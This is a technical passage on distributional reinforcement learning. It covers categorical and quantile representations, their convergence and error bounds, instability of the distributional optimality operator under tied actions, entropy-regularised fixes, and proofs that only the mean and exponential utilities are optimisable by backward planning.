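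Without discounting, exponential functions can also form a Bellman-closed set. Since e^(λ(R+G′)) = e^(λR) e^(λG′), the same rate λ works at every step. For the undiscounted total of ten coin tosses, for example, the mean of e^(λG) is ((1 + e^λ)/2)¹⁰. Marthe and colleagues prove that the functions e^(λx), xe^(λx), …, xᴸe^(λx) form a Bellman-closed set. The fixed rate also makes the exponential utility easy to compute step by step, but a discount factor below 1 changes the rate at each step.

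### Why quantiles and CVaR need more

Very different distributions can share the same first few moments. For example, a return that is uniform on [0, 2] has the same mean and variance as one that is 0.42 or 1.58 with equal probability, but only the first can fall below 0.4, which it does a fifth of the time. Quantiles or CVaR are more useful to store for someone interested in bad outcomes, but neither has an exact update of its own.

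Suppose the agent moves to state A with probability 0.6 and to state B otherwise, with no reward on the way and no discounting. B's return is always 10. If A's return is always 0, the median return before the move is 0. If A's return is instead 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, A's median is still 0, but the return before the move is 0 with probability 0.36, 10 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.24, so its median is 10. The medians of A and B are the same in both cases, so no formula can compute the earlier median from them.

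CVaR at level 0.5 fails on the same example. It is 0 for A and 10 for B in both cases, but one step earlier it is 0 in the first case and (0.14 × 10)/0.5 = 2.8 in the second. In the second case, the worst half of the mixture consists of the worst 60% of A and the worst 35% of B. The update therefore requires CVaR at levels 0.6 and 0.35, and finding those levels requires comparing the two distributions.

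Storing more quantiles does not remove the problem. For any number K of evenly spaced levels, Rowland and colleagues construct two decision processes whose return distributions have the same K quantiles at the next state but different quantiles one step earlier. Marthe and colleagues note that no known Bellman-closed set contains CVaR or the quantiles. To compute them, a program has to approximate the whole distribution.

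### Fixed locations with adjustable probabilities

A categorical representation fixes a list of locations z₁ < … < z_m and stores a probability for each. An exact update can move probability off the list. With locations at 0 and 1, for example, if γ = ½ and the reward is 0, the probability at 1 moves to ½. The categorical projection puts such probability back on the list by splitting it between the two neighbouring locations, in proportion to closeness. It would split the probability of an outcome of 0.3 by assigning 70% to 0 and 30% to 1. It assigns the probability of outcomes beyond either end of the list to the end location.

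The whole algorithm, for a known model and a fixed policy, has four steps:

1. Start with any probabilities on the locations, for every state.
2. For each state, go through every possible reward r, next state s′ and location z, and compute the outcome r + γz and its probability.
3. Split that probability between the two neighbouring locations.
4. Replace the probabilities of all states together, and repeat.

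*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) calls this categorical dynamic programming.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced the splitting rule in 2017 as a heuristic. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues showed that, of all distributions on the listed locations, the rule gives the one closest to the original in Cramér distance. A categorical distribution's cumulative distribution function is constant between neighbouring locations. The splitting rule sets that constant to the original function's average over the interval, which is the constant with the smallest squared error.

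Averaging also cannot increase the squared difference between two functions. The projection therefore never increases the Cramér distance between two distributions, and the exact update multiplies that distance by at most √γ. The two steps combined are a contraction with factor √γ, so repeating them converges to the same set of categorical distributions from any starting guess.

The projected update is also a contraction in the order-1 Wasserstein distance, with factor γ, but not in higher-order Wasserstein distances. For example, with locations 0 and 1, the projection leaves a guaranteed return of 0 unchanged but turns a guaranteed return of 0.01 into a 1% chance of 1 and a 99% chance of 0. This raises the order-2 distance between the two distributions from 0.01 to √0.01 = 0.1, and an update that multiplies distances by 0.99 is too weak to offset a tenfold increase.

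In the coin example, with locations 0, 1 and 2 and an initial guess that the return is always 0, the probabilities are (½, ½, 0) after one update, (3/8, ½, 1/8) after two and (5/16, ½, 3/16) after three. They converge to (¼, ½, ¼). This limit has the correct mean of 1, but its variance is ½ instead of ⅓.

The mean is correct because the splitting rule preserves it. For example, a return of 0.3 is split into 70% at 0 and 30% at 1, which still average 0.3. But splitting adds variance. At the fixed point, half of the probability lands midway between two locations after each exact update, and splitting it adds a variance of ¼ to that half, or ⅛ overall. The variance equation becomes σ² = ¼ + ⅛ + ¼σ², so σ² = ½. In general, with spacing g, one projection adds at most g²/4, and the excess variance at the fixed point is at most g²/(4(1 − γ²)). With 21 locations spaced 0.1 apart, the coin's variance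 would be too large by at most 0.0033. In their 2019 paper, Rowland and colleagues observed the same overestimate on a chain of states that ends in a reward whose distribution has two peaks.

The 2018 analysis by Rowland and colleagues also bounds the total error. If all true returns lie between the first and last locations, the squared Cramér distance between the fixed point and the true distribution is at most g/(1 − γ), where g is the largest gap between neighbouring locations. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, this squared distance is the sum of the squared distance from the true distribution to its projection and the squared distance from that projection to the fixed point. The first is at most g. The second is at most γ times the total, because one projected update maps the true distribution to its projection and leaves the fixed point unchanged. The bound guarantees convergence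 as the grid gets finer, but on a coarse grid it can be much larger than the actual error. For the coin, the bound is 2 and the actual squared distance is 1/24.

All of this depends on choosing the range well. Probability beyond the end locations is moved inwards to those locations, which also makes the mean wrong. Rowland and colleagues gave a small example in 2019 with locations 0, 1 and 2 and two actions. The first action's return has an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long upper tail. The second action's return is 1.85 minus a variable with that same distribution, so its mean is 0.85. Moving the tails inwards lowers the first mean to about 0.86 and raises the second to about 1.01, so a program that compares means picks the worse action.

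### Equal probabilities with adjustable locations

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) uses a quantile representation, which fixes the probability of each of N atoms at 1/N and stores their locations. This representation doesn't need a range set in advance, and its atoms can crowd together where the distribution is narrow and spread out where it is wide.

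The quantile projection cuts the distribution into N slices of equal probability, from the lowest outcomes to the highest, and puts one atom at the median of each slice. The atoms are therefore the quantiles at levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N), ..., (2N−1)/(2N). A median minimises the average distance to the outcomes in its slice, so no other choice of N equally likely atoms is closer to the original distribution in order-1 Wasserstein distance. For each update, a program lists every outcome r + γθ, where θ runs over the atoms of the next states. It then sorts the outcomes with their probabilities and reads off the N quantiles.

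The proof of convergence uses the largest gap between two quantile functions at any level, which is the Wasserstein distance of infinite order. Suppose two guesses are at most d apart in this distance at every state. If we match their quantiles and use the same reward and next state for both, as in the earlier coupling proof, the updated outcomes never differ by more than γd. Quantiles of the updated distributions at the same level therefore differ by at most γd. The projection only selects some of these quantiles, so the projected update is a contraction with factor γ.

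Dabney and colleagues show that contraction fails for every finite order. With a single atom, for example, the projection keeps only the median. If one return is 0 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 1, and another is 0 with probability 0.49 and otherwise 1, their order-1 distance is 0.02, but their medians are 0 and 1. Repeated updates still converge in every order, because the infinite-order distance is at least as large as all the others.

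Quantiles are not always unique, and the choice among them can change the answer. Suppose the coin's return distribution is stored as two atoms θ₁ ≤ θ₂, at levels ¼ and ¾. After an exact update, the outcomes ½θ₁, ½θ₂, 1 + ½θ₁ and 1 + ½θ₂ each have probability ¼. The cumulative distribution function reaches ¼ at the first outcome and stays there until the second, so every number from ½θ₁ to ½θ₂ is a ¼-quantile. Likewise, every number from 1 + ½θ₁ to 1 + ½θ₂ is a ¾-quantile.

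If the program always takes the lowest valid quantile, the atoms satisfy θ₁ = ½θ₁ and θ₂ = 1 + ½θ₁, so they settle at 0 and 1, and their mean is half the true value. If it takes the midpoint of each interval, they settle at 0.5 and 1.5, which are the true quantiles. If it takes the highest valid quantile, they settle at 1 and 2.

| Format, for the coin example | Where it settles | Mean | Variance | Order-1 Wasserstein error |
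|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distribution | uniform on [0, 2] | 1 | ⅓ | 0 |
| Categorical at 0, 1, 2 | probabilities ¼, ½, ¼ | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Two quantile atoms, lowest valid quantile | 0 and 1 | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| Two quantile atoms, midpoint | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

Each convention gives a contraction with a single fixed point, but the fixed point can differ between conventions. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, trace the ambiguity to flat stretches in the cumulative distribution function. If the function is strictly increasing, each quantile is unique. The choice of convention also matters less with more atoms. For example, with an even number N of atoms and the lowest valid quantiles, the coin's atoms settle at 0, 2/N, 4/N and so on. Their mean is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.99 for 100 atoms.

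### Error bounds and what they leave out

The same bound on order-1 Wasserstein error holds for both formats. Let D be the fixed point's error in the worst state. An exact update of the fixed point lies within γD of the true return distributions, and the projection then moves it by some amount e. The result is the fixed point again, so D ≤ γD + e, which gives D ≤ e/(1 − γ).

The quantile projection places each atom so that half of its slice's probability lies on either side, which means the average distance moved within a slice is at most half the slice's width. If returns lie in an interval of length I, e is therefore at most I/(2N). The categorical projection splits probability between neighboring locations, moving it by at most half a gap on average, so e is at most g/2. With m evenly spaced locations, this bound is I/(2(m − 1)), nearly the same as the quantile bound. For the coin, both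 bounds equal 1, while the errors in the table are ¼ and ½.

Rowland and colleagues published the first error bound for the quantile format in 2019. In the same terms, their bound is 3I/(N(1 − γ)). It is six times as large because they count the projection error three times and bound it by I/N each time. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/N.

If rewards have no upper or lower limit, I is infinite and the argument fails. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) shows that the error in the mean still goes to zero as the number of atoms, m, grows. The error shrinks like √(log m)/m if the rewards' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and can shrink more slowly if they are heavier.

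A small average error can hide a rare but serious outcome. With 100 quantile atoms, the lowest level is 0.005, so the projection deletes any isolated disaster with a probability below half a per cent. A 1-in-400 chance of losing 4,000 lowers the mean return by 10, but the stored distribution would omit it. In a 2019 paper, Rowland and colleagues use this effect to prove that storing quantiles can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. For K atoms, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/(4K) and otherwise 0, and the other always gives 1/(8K). All K quantiles of the first action are 0, so the second has the higher stored mean, although its true mean is half as large.

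A small Wasserstein error also doesn't guarantee that any particular quantile is accurate. In another of their examples, a starting state leads to one of two next states, the second very slightly more likely than the first. The first pays 1 and the second pays −1, except that each pays 0 with a probability just under 1/(2K). The K quantiles miss these zeros, so the program computes a median of −γ for the starting state. The true median is 0, because the zeros lie in the middle of the distribution. For every odd K, however large, there is a process of this kind for which the computed median is off by γ, even though the order-1 Wasserstein error at the starting state is only about γ/K.

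For other statistics, a small Wasserstein error is enough. If a utility function f never has a slope steeper than L, moving probability by an average distance D changes the expected utility by at most LD. The same bound holds for CVaR at level τ with L = 1/τ, so the guarantee is weaker further into the tail. The probability of a positive return has no such bound, because moving probability a tiny distance across zero can change it completely.

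### Seventy coin tosses

Marthe and colleagues extend the error bound to problems that end after H steps and have no discounting. Let Δ be the range of a single reward, so that returns have a range of at most HΔ. Each quantile projection then adds an error of at most HΔ/(2N). Undiscounted updates do not shrink errors from earlier steps, so the errors can add up over all H steps, to

H²Δ/(2N).

A problem that is twice as long therefore needs four times as many atoms for the same guarantee.

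Marthe and colleagues checked this on a chain of 70 states with a fair coin toss at every state, again for a reward of 0 or 1. The undiscounted total has few possible values, so they could compute its exact distribution and compare it with a quantile representation of N = 1,000 atoms. The two can differ even when the exact distribution has far fewer than 1,000 possible values, because each atom carries a probability of exactly 1/1,000. After four tosses, a total of 0 has probability 1/16, which would take 62.5 atoms. They report that the measured Wasserstein error matched the sum of the projection errors, and that the theoretical bound was only about twice as large.

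They also computed CVaR at levels 0.1 and 0.25, where the slopes L are 10 and 4. The error grew with the square of the horizon, as predicted, and the bound, rescaled by a factor of 5, followed it closely. Because a single chain with identical rewards is an easy test, they also constructed a process in which every projection error is as large as the bound allows. The total error still stayed below H²Δ/(2N), so the bound may never be attained exactly.

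This method is poorly suited to the exponential utility, whose slope grows exponentially with the range of returns, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. Without discounting, a program can avoid the approximation by updating the mean of e^(λG) directly.

### Continuous rewards, vector returns and characteristic functions

When rewards have a continuous distribution, even one exact update turns a few atoms into a continuous distribution. Its cumulative distribution function is easy to evaluate at any point, as a weighted sum of shifted reward distributions, but finding its quantiles requires a search. To limit this search, the quantile-spline algorithm of Gerstenberg and colleagues evaluates the function at a chosen number of points, joins them with straight lines, and reads approximate quantiles off the resulting curve. These quantiles determine where the atoms go, but the atoms' probabilities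 come from the true updated distribution. An error in a quantile can therefore put an atom in a slightly worse place without making its probability wrong.

Returns with several components are difficult to store in either of the main formats. A grid with 51 locations per component has 132,651 points for three components. Quantiles depend on sorting outcomes from low to high, and vectors have no natural order. Kernel distances such as the maximum mean discrepancy don't require an order, because they use only a score for how alike two outcomes are. On a fixed set of points, the squared discrepancy is a quadratic function of the probabilities, so finding the closest distribution is a standard convex optimisation problem. The number of points needed to cover the space can still be very large.

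Characteristic functions, φ(ω) = E[e^(iωG)], offer another way to describe a return. They have a simple exact update,

φ_s(ω) = E[e^(iωR) φ_S′(γω)],

on which Farahmand based an algorithm called characteristic value iteration in 2019. To find the value at frequency ω, the update needs the value at γω, then at γ²ω, and so on, which is the same endless sequence that prevents exponentials from being Bellman closed. Here, though, the frequencies approach 0, where every characteristic function equals 1, so a program can stop after enough steps with little error.

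*φTD* (Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues, 2026) uses characteristic functions to fit formats that have no simple projection rule. The categorical format fixes the locations and the quantile format fixes the probabilities, but if both are free, no convenient formula gives the closest distribution. The squared Cramér distance is a weighted average of squared differences between characteristic functions, so a program can estimate it from randomly chosen frequencies. φTD reduces this estimate in small steps instead of computing a projection. With fixed locations, it can settle only at the categorical fixed point, and with equal probabilities, only at one of the quantile fixed points.

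The method also works with mixtures of continuous distributions, such as normal distributions, provided their characteristic functions have a formula. A well-chosen family can save a lot of memory. For example, the coin's return is uniform, so storing the two endpoints of a uniform distribution would represent it exactly.

Mousseau and colleagues compared formats by fitting neural networks to rewards from four known families of distributions. For normal rewards, the squared Cramér error was 0.0271 with a standard categorical method, 0.0096 with a standard quantile method and 0.0046 with φTD when it fitted both locations and probabilities. For mixtures of normal distributions, φTD had a slightly lower error when the probabilities were fixed to be equal (0.0086) than when they were fitted (0.0103). The researchers suggest that the more flexible format is harder to estimate from limited data.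 They fitted only single rewards, so they did not test how errors build up over repeated Bellman updates.

Storing both a free location and a free probability also takes twice as many numbers per atom, and Mousseau and colleagues leave open whether it would be better to use that memory for a categorical grid with twice as many locations. Many of the new families are not convex, meaning that a mixture of two members may not belong to the family. This makes the method hard to analyse, and nobody has yet established when it converges for these families.

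## Proofs for choosing actions by the mean: when return distributions do not settle

An agent that is looking for a good policy has to compare actions, so it stores a return distribution η(s,a) for every state s and action a. Write Q(s,a) for the mean of η(s,a). Most programs choose by the mean: in each state s they take an action a⋆(s) with the highest Q(s,a). The distributional optimality operator makes this choice at the next state and passes back the chosen action's whole distribution. Its output at (s,a) is the distribution of

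R + γX, with X drawn from η(S′, a⋆(S′)).

This is the update for a fixed policy, except that the policy now depends on the guess. The operator also needs a rule for choosing between actions with equal means. Ordinary value iteration does not need one, because tied actions have the same value, but here they can have very different return distributions.

### The means converge as usual

The mean of the updated distribution at (s,a) is

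r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Q(s′, a⋆(s′)) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′),

because a⋆(s′) attains the maximum. The right-hand side is one sweep of ordinary value iteration. The largest error in the means therefore shrinks to at most γ times its size at every update, whatever shape the distributions have and however the program breaks ties.

The result carries over to the categorical format if no outcome falls outside its range, but not to the quantile format, because quantile projection can change a distribution's mean.

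### A small error with a large effect

The distributions behave much less well. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* shows this with two states, which we call the start and the junction. The agent always moves from the start to the junction and receives no reward. At the junction, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal probability. Both actions end the process, and there is no discounting.

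The risky action has mean ε. If ε is slightly above 0, the operator chooses the risky action and passes the two-point distribution back to the start. If ε is slightly below 0, it passes back a certain return of 0. These two distributions are 1 apart in order-1 Wasserstein distance for any ε between −1 and 1, since half of the probability has to move 1 + ε and the other half 1 − ε. An arbitrarily small change at the junction can thus move the start's distribution by 1, so, as Munos points out, the operator is not even continuous.

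The operator is therefore not a contraction in this distance. Let ε = 0.01, and suppose a guess is correct everywhere except that it puts the risky outcomes at −0.01 ± 1, which is 0.02 too low. Its distance from the truth is 0.02. The next update picks the safe action, which makes the start's mean wrong by only 0.01 but its distribution wrong by 1, fifty times the guess's original distance. A discount factor of 0.99 would only reduce the distribution's error to 0.99.

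At ε = 0 the two actions tie. Suppose the tie-breaking rule picks the risky action when the start state's current estimated return distribution is a certain 0, and the safe action otherwise. Then the estimate alternates forever between a certain 0 and an even chance of 1 and −1, and the operator has no fixed point. The operator isn't a contraction under any distance, because each update swaps these two distributions and leaves the distance between them unchanged.

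### When the optimal policy is unique

The distributions do converge if each state has exactly one optimal action. Assume finitely many states, and let Δ be the smallest gap in any state between the optimal means of the best and second-best actions. The means converge, so eventually they are all within Δ/2 of their optimal values. From then on, the best action has the highest stored mean in every state, so the operator applies the same policy at every update. The contraction proof for a fixed policy then applies, and the distributions converge to the return distributions of the optimal policy. The textbook by Bellemare and colleagues gives the theorem in this form.

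A narrow gap delays convergence, though not by much. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.02 and initial means wrong by at most 10, the chosen actions are certain to be right after 688 updates. Each tenfold narrowing of the gap adds about 229 updates. Until the actions are right, the distributions need not get closer to their limit.

With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest gap, and so no single number of updates after which the greedy action is right in every state. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* therefore proves convergence one state at a time. For each state, the proof uses enough updates to make the greedy action right in that state, in most of the states that can follow, in most of their successors, and so on for as many steps as still matter after discounting. Every state's distribution converges, but some may take far longer than others.

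If the optimal policy is unique, projected categorical updates converge to that policy's categorical fixed point. Rowland and colleagues extended this result in 2018 to a program that learns from sampled transitions, under the same assumption.

### When several policies tie

A variant of the coin example, also from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, shows what can happen otherwise. It has a single state, γ = ½ and two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½, and the second tosses the coin for a reward of 0 or 1. Every policy has a mean return of 1 and is therefore optimal. Always taking the first action gives a return of exactly 1, while always taking the second gives a return that is uniform on [0, 2].

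If the agent takes the sure ½ once and then always tosses the coin, its return is uniform on [½, 1½]. No policy that stays the same from step to step has this return distribution. If such a policy never tosses, its return is exactly 1. If it sometimes tosses, its first three rewards can all be zero, which limits the return to at most ¼, below the minimum of ½.

Repeated updates can produce such distributions because each update adds one step to the start of the process, using whichever action the operator currently selects. If the selected action alternates, the variance of the stored return ends up alternating between 4/15 and 1/15, while the mean stays at 1.

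The 2017 paper proves that, in the general case, the stored distributions get ever closer to the set of return distributions of nonstationary optimal policies, which may switch from one optimal policy to another at each step. Every distribution in this set has the optimal mean, but the stored distributions may never settle on any one member of it.

A fixed order of preference among the optimal policies restores a unique fixed point. Jaquette found a natural order of this kind in 1973, by comparing policies on successive moments of the return. But the updates may still fail to reach the fixed point, as we can see by changing what follows the junction. Let ε = 0, let the safe action lead to a state A and the risky one to a state B, and let the process then alternate between A and B forever without reward. The true return from A and B is 0. Suppose the first guess is 1 for A and −1 for B. Each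 update swaps the two errors and multiplies them by γ, so the guess for A runs through 1, −γ, γ², −γ³ and so on, and the guess for B is always its negative. The safe action has the higher mean after one update and the risky action after the next. Because they never tie exactly, the tie-breaking rule is never used, and the distribution at the start keeps alternating even though all the means converge to 0.

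Near-ties are common, though exact ties may be rare outside games and textbook problems. An agent that acts a hundred times a second loses very little by one poor choice, because it can choose again a hundredth of a second later. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that as the time between decisions goes to zero, the gaps between the actions' means vanish faster than other differences between their return distributions. A tiny error in the means can then determine which of two noticeably different distributions the update passes back.

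### What the instability harms

Average reward is safe. The means converge at the usual rate, and the classical bound on the loss of a greedy policy still applies.

Estimates of risk can depend on which optimal policy the program finds. In the single-state example, CVaR at level 0.1 is 1 for the policy that always takes the sure ½ and 0.1 for the policy that always tosses the coin. Both policies are optimal, so either number is of little use unless the program also reports the policy. Two runs of the same program can reach the same average reward but choose different actions and take different amounts of risk.

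A subtler problem is that the stored distribution may not describe the agent's behaviour. After n updates, it describes an agent that follows the latest greedy policy for one step, the previous one for the next step, and so on back to the first. An agent that always follows the latest greedy policy can have a different return distribution. This is easy to fix by keeping the policy fixed once the means have settled and evaluating it with the fixed-policy operator. The result is then correct for that policy, but another run may still settle on a different one.

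Bellemare, Dabney and Munos left open in 2017 whether these oscillations matter in practice. They suspected that learning by small gradient steps averages the competing distributions and so reduces the oscillation, but they did not test this separately.

*One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids the difficulty by keeping only the randomness of the next step. It uses the distribution of R + γV(S′), where V(S′) is the mean return from the next state. This distribution converges because the means converge, but it leaves out later risks. In the two-state example, the computed return from the start would have no randomness, whichever action the agent takes at the junction.

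### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Another remedy is to keep the full return and change the objective. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward at every state. The penalty is a temperature τ > 0 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from a reference policy π_ref, such as choosing actions uniformly at random. With a uniform reference, subtracting this penalty is the same, up to a constant, as adding the maximum-entropy bonus for unpredictable behaviour.

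For each temperature exactly one policy is optimal, and it has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) e^(Q(s,a)/τ),

where Q now includes the later penalties. The probabilities change smoothly with the means, so the jump disappears. In the two-state example with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, raising ε from −0.001 to 0.001 raises the probability of the risky action from 0.4975 to 0.5025. The distribution passed back to the start moves by about 0.006, where it used to move by 1.

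Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards and a fixed temperature, repeated updates converge from any starting guess with a finite p-th moment. The order-1 Wasserstein error after n updates is at most proportional to

nγⁿ / ((1 − γ)√τ).

The factor n arises because the policy keeps shifting slightly while the distributions contract, and each shift adds a little error. The bound gets worse as the penalty gets weaker because √τ is in the denominator.

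The limit is the distribution of reward minus penalties, under a policy that gives up some reward to stay near the reference. Recovering an ordinary optimal policy requires letting τ go to 0. With finitely many states and actions, the policies then converge to the optimal policy that stays closest to the reference on average over the states it visits. In larger problems, it is unclear whether they converge.

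The penalties shrink in proportion to τ, but the formula for the policy divides them by τ. Suppose that two actions are equally good. The first leads to a state where the agent can choose freely between two equally good actions forever. The second leads to a state where one of the two actions is always worse, and avoiding it incurs a penalty of about τ ln 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties add up to 9τ ln 2. Dividing by τ leaves 9 ln 2, so the agent is 2⁹ = 512 times as likely to choose the first action as the second, however small the temperature τ is.

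Jhaveri and colleagues therefore compute Q at a temperature σ much lower than τ, for instance σ = τ², and then form the policy at temperature τ. In the example, the factor becomes 2^(9τ), which is 1.06 at τ = 0.01 and tends to 1 as τ → 0. As both temperatures go to zero with σ/τ → 0, the policy converges to the reference policy restricted to optimal actions. If the reference is uniform, the limiting policy chooses all optimal actions equally often. If there are finitely many actions, the policy's return distributions also converge.

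Their simulations agree with the theory. In a process with three states and γ = 0.9, the policy computed at a single temperature settled on one of two optimal actions in the first state, while the policy computed with two temperatures approached an even split between them. In another process, one optimal action returned 2 for certain and the other returned 0 or 4 with equal probability. With a single temperature, the estimated return distribution depended on whether the arithmetic was 32-bit or 64-bit. With two temperatures, both estimates approached the intended distribution, though rounding still had some effect.

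The theorem gives no rate for this last limit, so it doesn't show how low the temperatures must be for a given accuracy. The reference policy also has to give the optimal actions enough probability. For example, if actions are numbers between 0 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and only the action ½ earns a reward, the method never finds that action because the reference policy picks it with probability zero.

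Wang and colleagues proved a Cramér contraction for maximum-entropy learning. The proof covers fixed policies but not updates that also change the policy. They add a bonus of −α ln π(a|s) for each action after the first, where α > 0 sets its size, and the updates converge to the distribution of rewards and bonuses together. Because the bonus depends on the action drawn, it adds randomness. For example, a policy that takes one of two actions 90% of the time earns a bonus of 0.11α for that action and 2.30α for the other. Measuring the risk in the rewards alone requires evaluating the policy again without the bonus.

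With a uniform reference, the policy that Jhaveri and colleagues reach is well defined but not cautious. If one action always returns 2 and the other returns 0 or 4 with equal probability, the agent takes each action half the time. It therefore gets 0 a quarter of the time, which it could avoid without lowering its average reward. A reference that gives the safe action more probability would reduce this risk, but whoever sets it would have to know beforehand which action is safe.

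## Proofs of which goals can be optimised from the current state alone

A program could limit risk by changing its criterion for choosing actions instead of relying on a reference policy. It could store the return distribution of every action, choose the action with the highest CVaR or the best chance of reaching a target, and pass that action's distribution back as before. For most criteria, this procedure can fail to find the best policy even if it stores every distribution exactly.

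### Measuring a policy and finding the best one

The CVaR of a given policy is easy to compute by averaging the worst outcomes in its return distribution. Finding the policy with the best CVaR is much harder. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies (more than 10¹⁵) even if actions depend only on the current state, which is too many to evaluate individually. Dynamic programming avoids this search by working backwards from the end and choosing each state's action separately. This is valid only if the best action in a state does not depend on the rewards the agent has already received, or on those it would have received in some other state.

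A recursion that correctly evaluates a fixed policy can therefore still fail to find an optimal one. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves a correct recursion for the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) of a fixed policy, where EVaR is a relative of CVaR built from entropic risk measures. Using the same recursion to choose actions can produce a suboptimal policy, and CVaR has the same problem.

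### A two-step gamble

Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 6 with equal probability and arrives in the same state either way. It then chooses between a sure 4 and a bet that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent's goal is a total of at least 10.

An agent that doesn't remember the first payment succeeds with probability ½ whether it always takes the 4, which works if the first payment was 6, or always bets, which works if it wins the bet. Choosing at random between the two doesn't help. An agent that remembers the first payment can take the 4 after a 6, which guarantees success, and bet after a 0, which succeeds half the time, so its overall probability of success is ¾.

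| Rule for the second step | Mean total | Probability of at least 10 | CVaR at level ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 4 | 7 | ½ | 4 |
| Always bet | 8 | ½ | 3 |
| Take 4 after a 6, bet after a 0 | 7.5 | ¾ | 5 |
| Bet after a 6, take 4 after a 0 | 7.5 | ¼ | 4 |

The mean is the only goal that a rule ignoring the first payment can maximise. Maximising CVaR also requires remembering that payment. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because betting with probability q regardless of the first payment gives a CVaR of 4 − q.

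The agent lacks information about the first payment, which has already been made. More detail about the future would not help, because the distributions of the 4 and the bet are already exact.

### Independence and translation

Marthe and colleagues call a statistical functional Bellman optimisable if backward planning with exact return distributions finds an optimal policy in every undiscounted process of fixed length. At each state, the planner takes the action whose return distribution scores highest under the functional and passes that distribution back to the preceding step. An undiscounted update only adds reward to this distribution and mixes it with those of other next states. The chosen action must still be optimal after both operations, and they prove that this requires the functional to have two properties.

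Independence requires that if distribution A scores at least as high as B, then for any third distribution C and probability p, the mixture of A (with probability p) and C scores at least as high as the same mixture of B and C. If this fails, we can build a process that moves with probability p to a state where the agent chooses between A and B, and otherwise gives C. The planner picks A in that state, although B would give the better distribution at the start.

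CVaR at level ½ fails this test. It scores the sure 4 at 4 and the bet at 0, because the worst half of the bet's outcomes are all 0. Now suppose the agent faces this choice only half the time and otherwise receives a sure 10. If it takes the 4, the worst half of its outcomes are all 4, so CVaR is 4. If it bets, it gets 0 with probability ¼ and 10 with probability ¾. The worst half is then split equally between 0 and 10, so CVaR is 5. Betting is therefore optimal from the start and requires no memory, but backward planning misses this policy because it rejects the bet before it reaches the start.

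The translation condition requires that if A scores at least as high as B, it still does after the same constant is added to every outcome of both. Otherwise, the planner fails in a process that gives this constant as reward first and then offers the choice. CVaR meets the condition because adding a constant to every outcome raises CVaR by that constant. The probability of reaching 10 does not, because the bet scores higher than the 4 without added reward, but the 4 scores higher once 6 is added to both.

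Much more ordinary goals also can't be optimised from the current state alone. Suppose an agent maximises the mean square root of its total, a standard way to model caution when returns are never negative. Starting from nothing, it values the bet the same as a sure 2.5, so it takes the sure 4 instead. After a payment of 6, the bet gives a total of 6 or 16, which it values the same as a sure 10.4, so it prefers the bet to a sure total of 10. It accepts more risk as its total grows, so its best rule is the opposite of the one for reaching 10.

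Both properties include ties. If two distributions score equally, the planner may pick either, so they must still score equally after mixing or translation.

### The proof that only the mean and exponentials remain

In economics, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the independence property to justify expected utility. They reduced every gamble to a bet between two fixed outcomes. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, and a chooser prefers more to less. By continuity, each sure amount x is as good as a bet that gives 10 with some probability u(x) and otherwise 0. If u(4) = 0.6, independence lets us replace a 4 inside any larger gamble with a 60% chance of 10. An even gamble between 4 and 10 is then as good as an 80% chance of 10. In general, a gamble X is as good as winning 10 with probability E[u(X)], so the chooser ranks gambles by expected utility.

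A continuous, Bellman-optimisable functional must therefore rank distributions as E[f(G)] does, for some continuous function f. "Continuous" here means that a small change in order-1 Wasserstein distance has only a small effect on the score. Marthe and colleagues then use translation to find f. Let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good as an even gamble between 0 and h. This tie must survive the addition of any x, so

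½[f(x) + f(x + h)] = f(x + φ(h))  for every x.

Differentiating twice with respect to h gives

½f″(x + h) = φ″(h) f′(x + φ(h)) + φ′(h)² f″(x + φ(h)).

At h = 0 we have φ(0) = 0, and the first derivative of the equation gives φ′(0) = ½. Substituting these values leaves

f″(x) = κf′(x), with κ = 4φ″(0).

The constant κ does not depend on x. If it is zero, f is a straight line and the goal is the mean. Otherwise f(x) = c₁e^(κx) + c₂, an exponential utility. (If f is not smooth enough to differentiate, we can first average it over small shifts of x. The average satisfies the same equation with the same φ.)

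Without discounting, the only continuous functionals that backward planning can always optimise are the mean, the exponential utilities, and functionals that rank distributions the same way as one of these, such as the entropic risk measures.

A similar result already existed in finance. In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) study risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the outcome and are consistent over time, meaning that today's value of a gamble equals today's value of what it will be worth tomorrow. They prove that, under a continuity condition, such a measure must come from an expected utility. If adding a sure amount of cash must change the value by exactly that amount, only the entropic family remains, with the mean and the worst case as limits. Their proof uses random walks instead of a differential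 equation and does not cover choosing actions, so it supports the conclusion independently. They trace related results on averages and insurance premiums back to Nagumo, de Finetti and Gerber.

### The exponential Bellman equation

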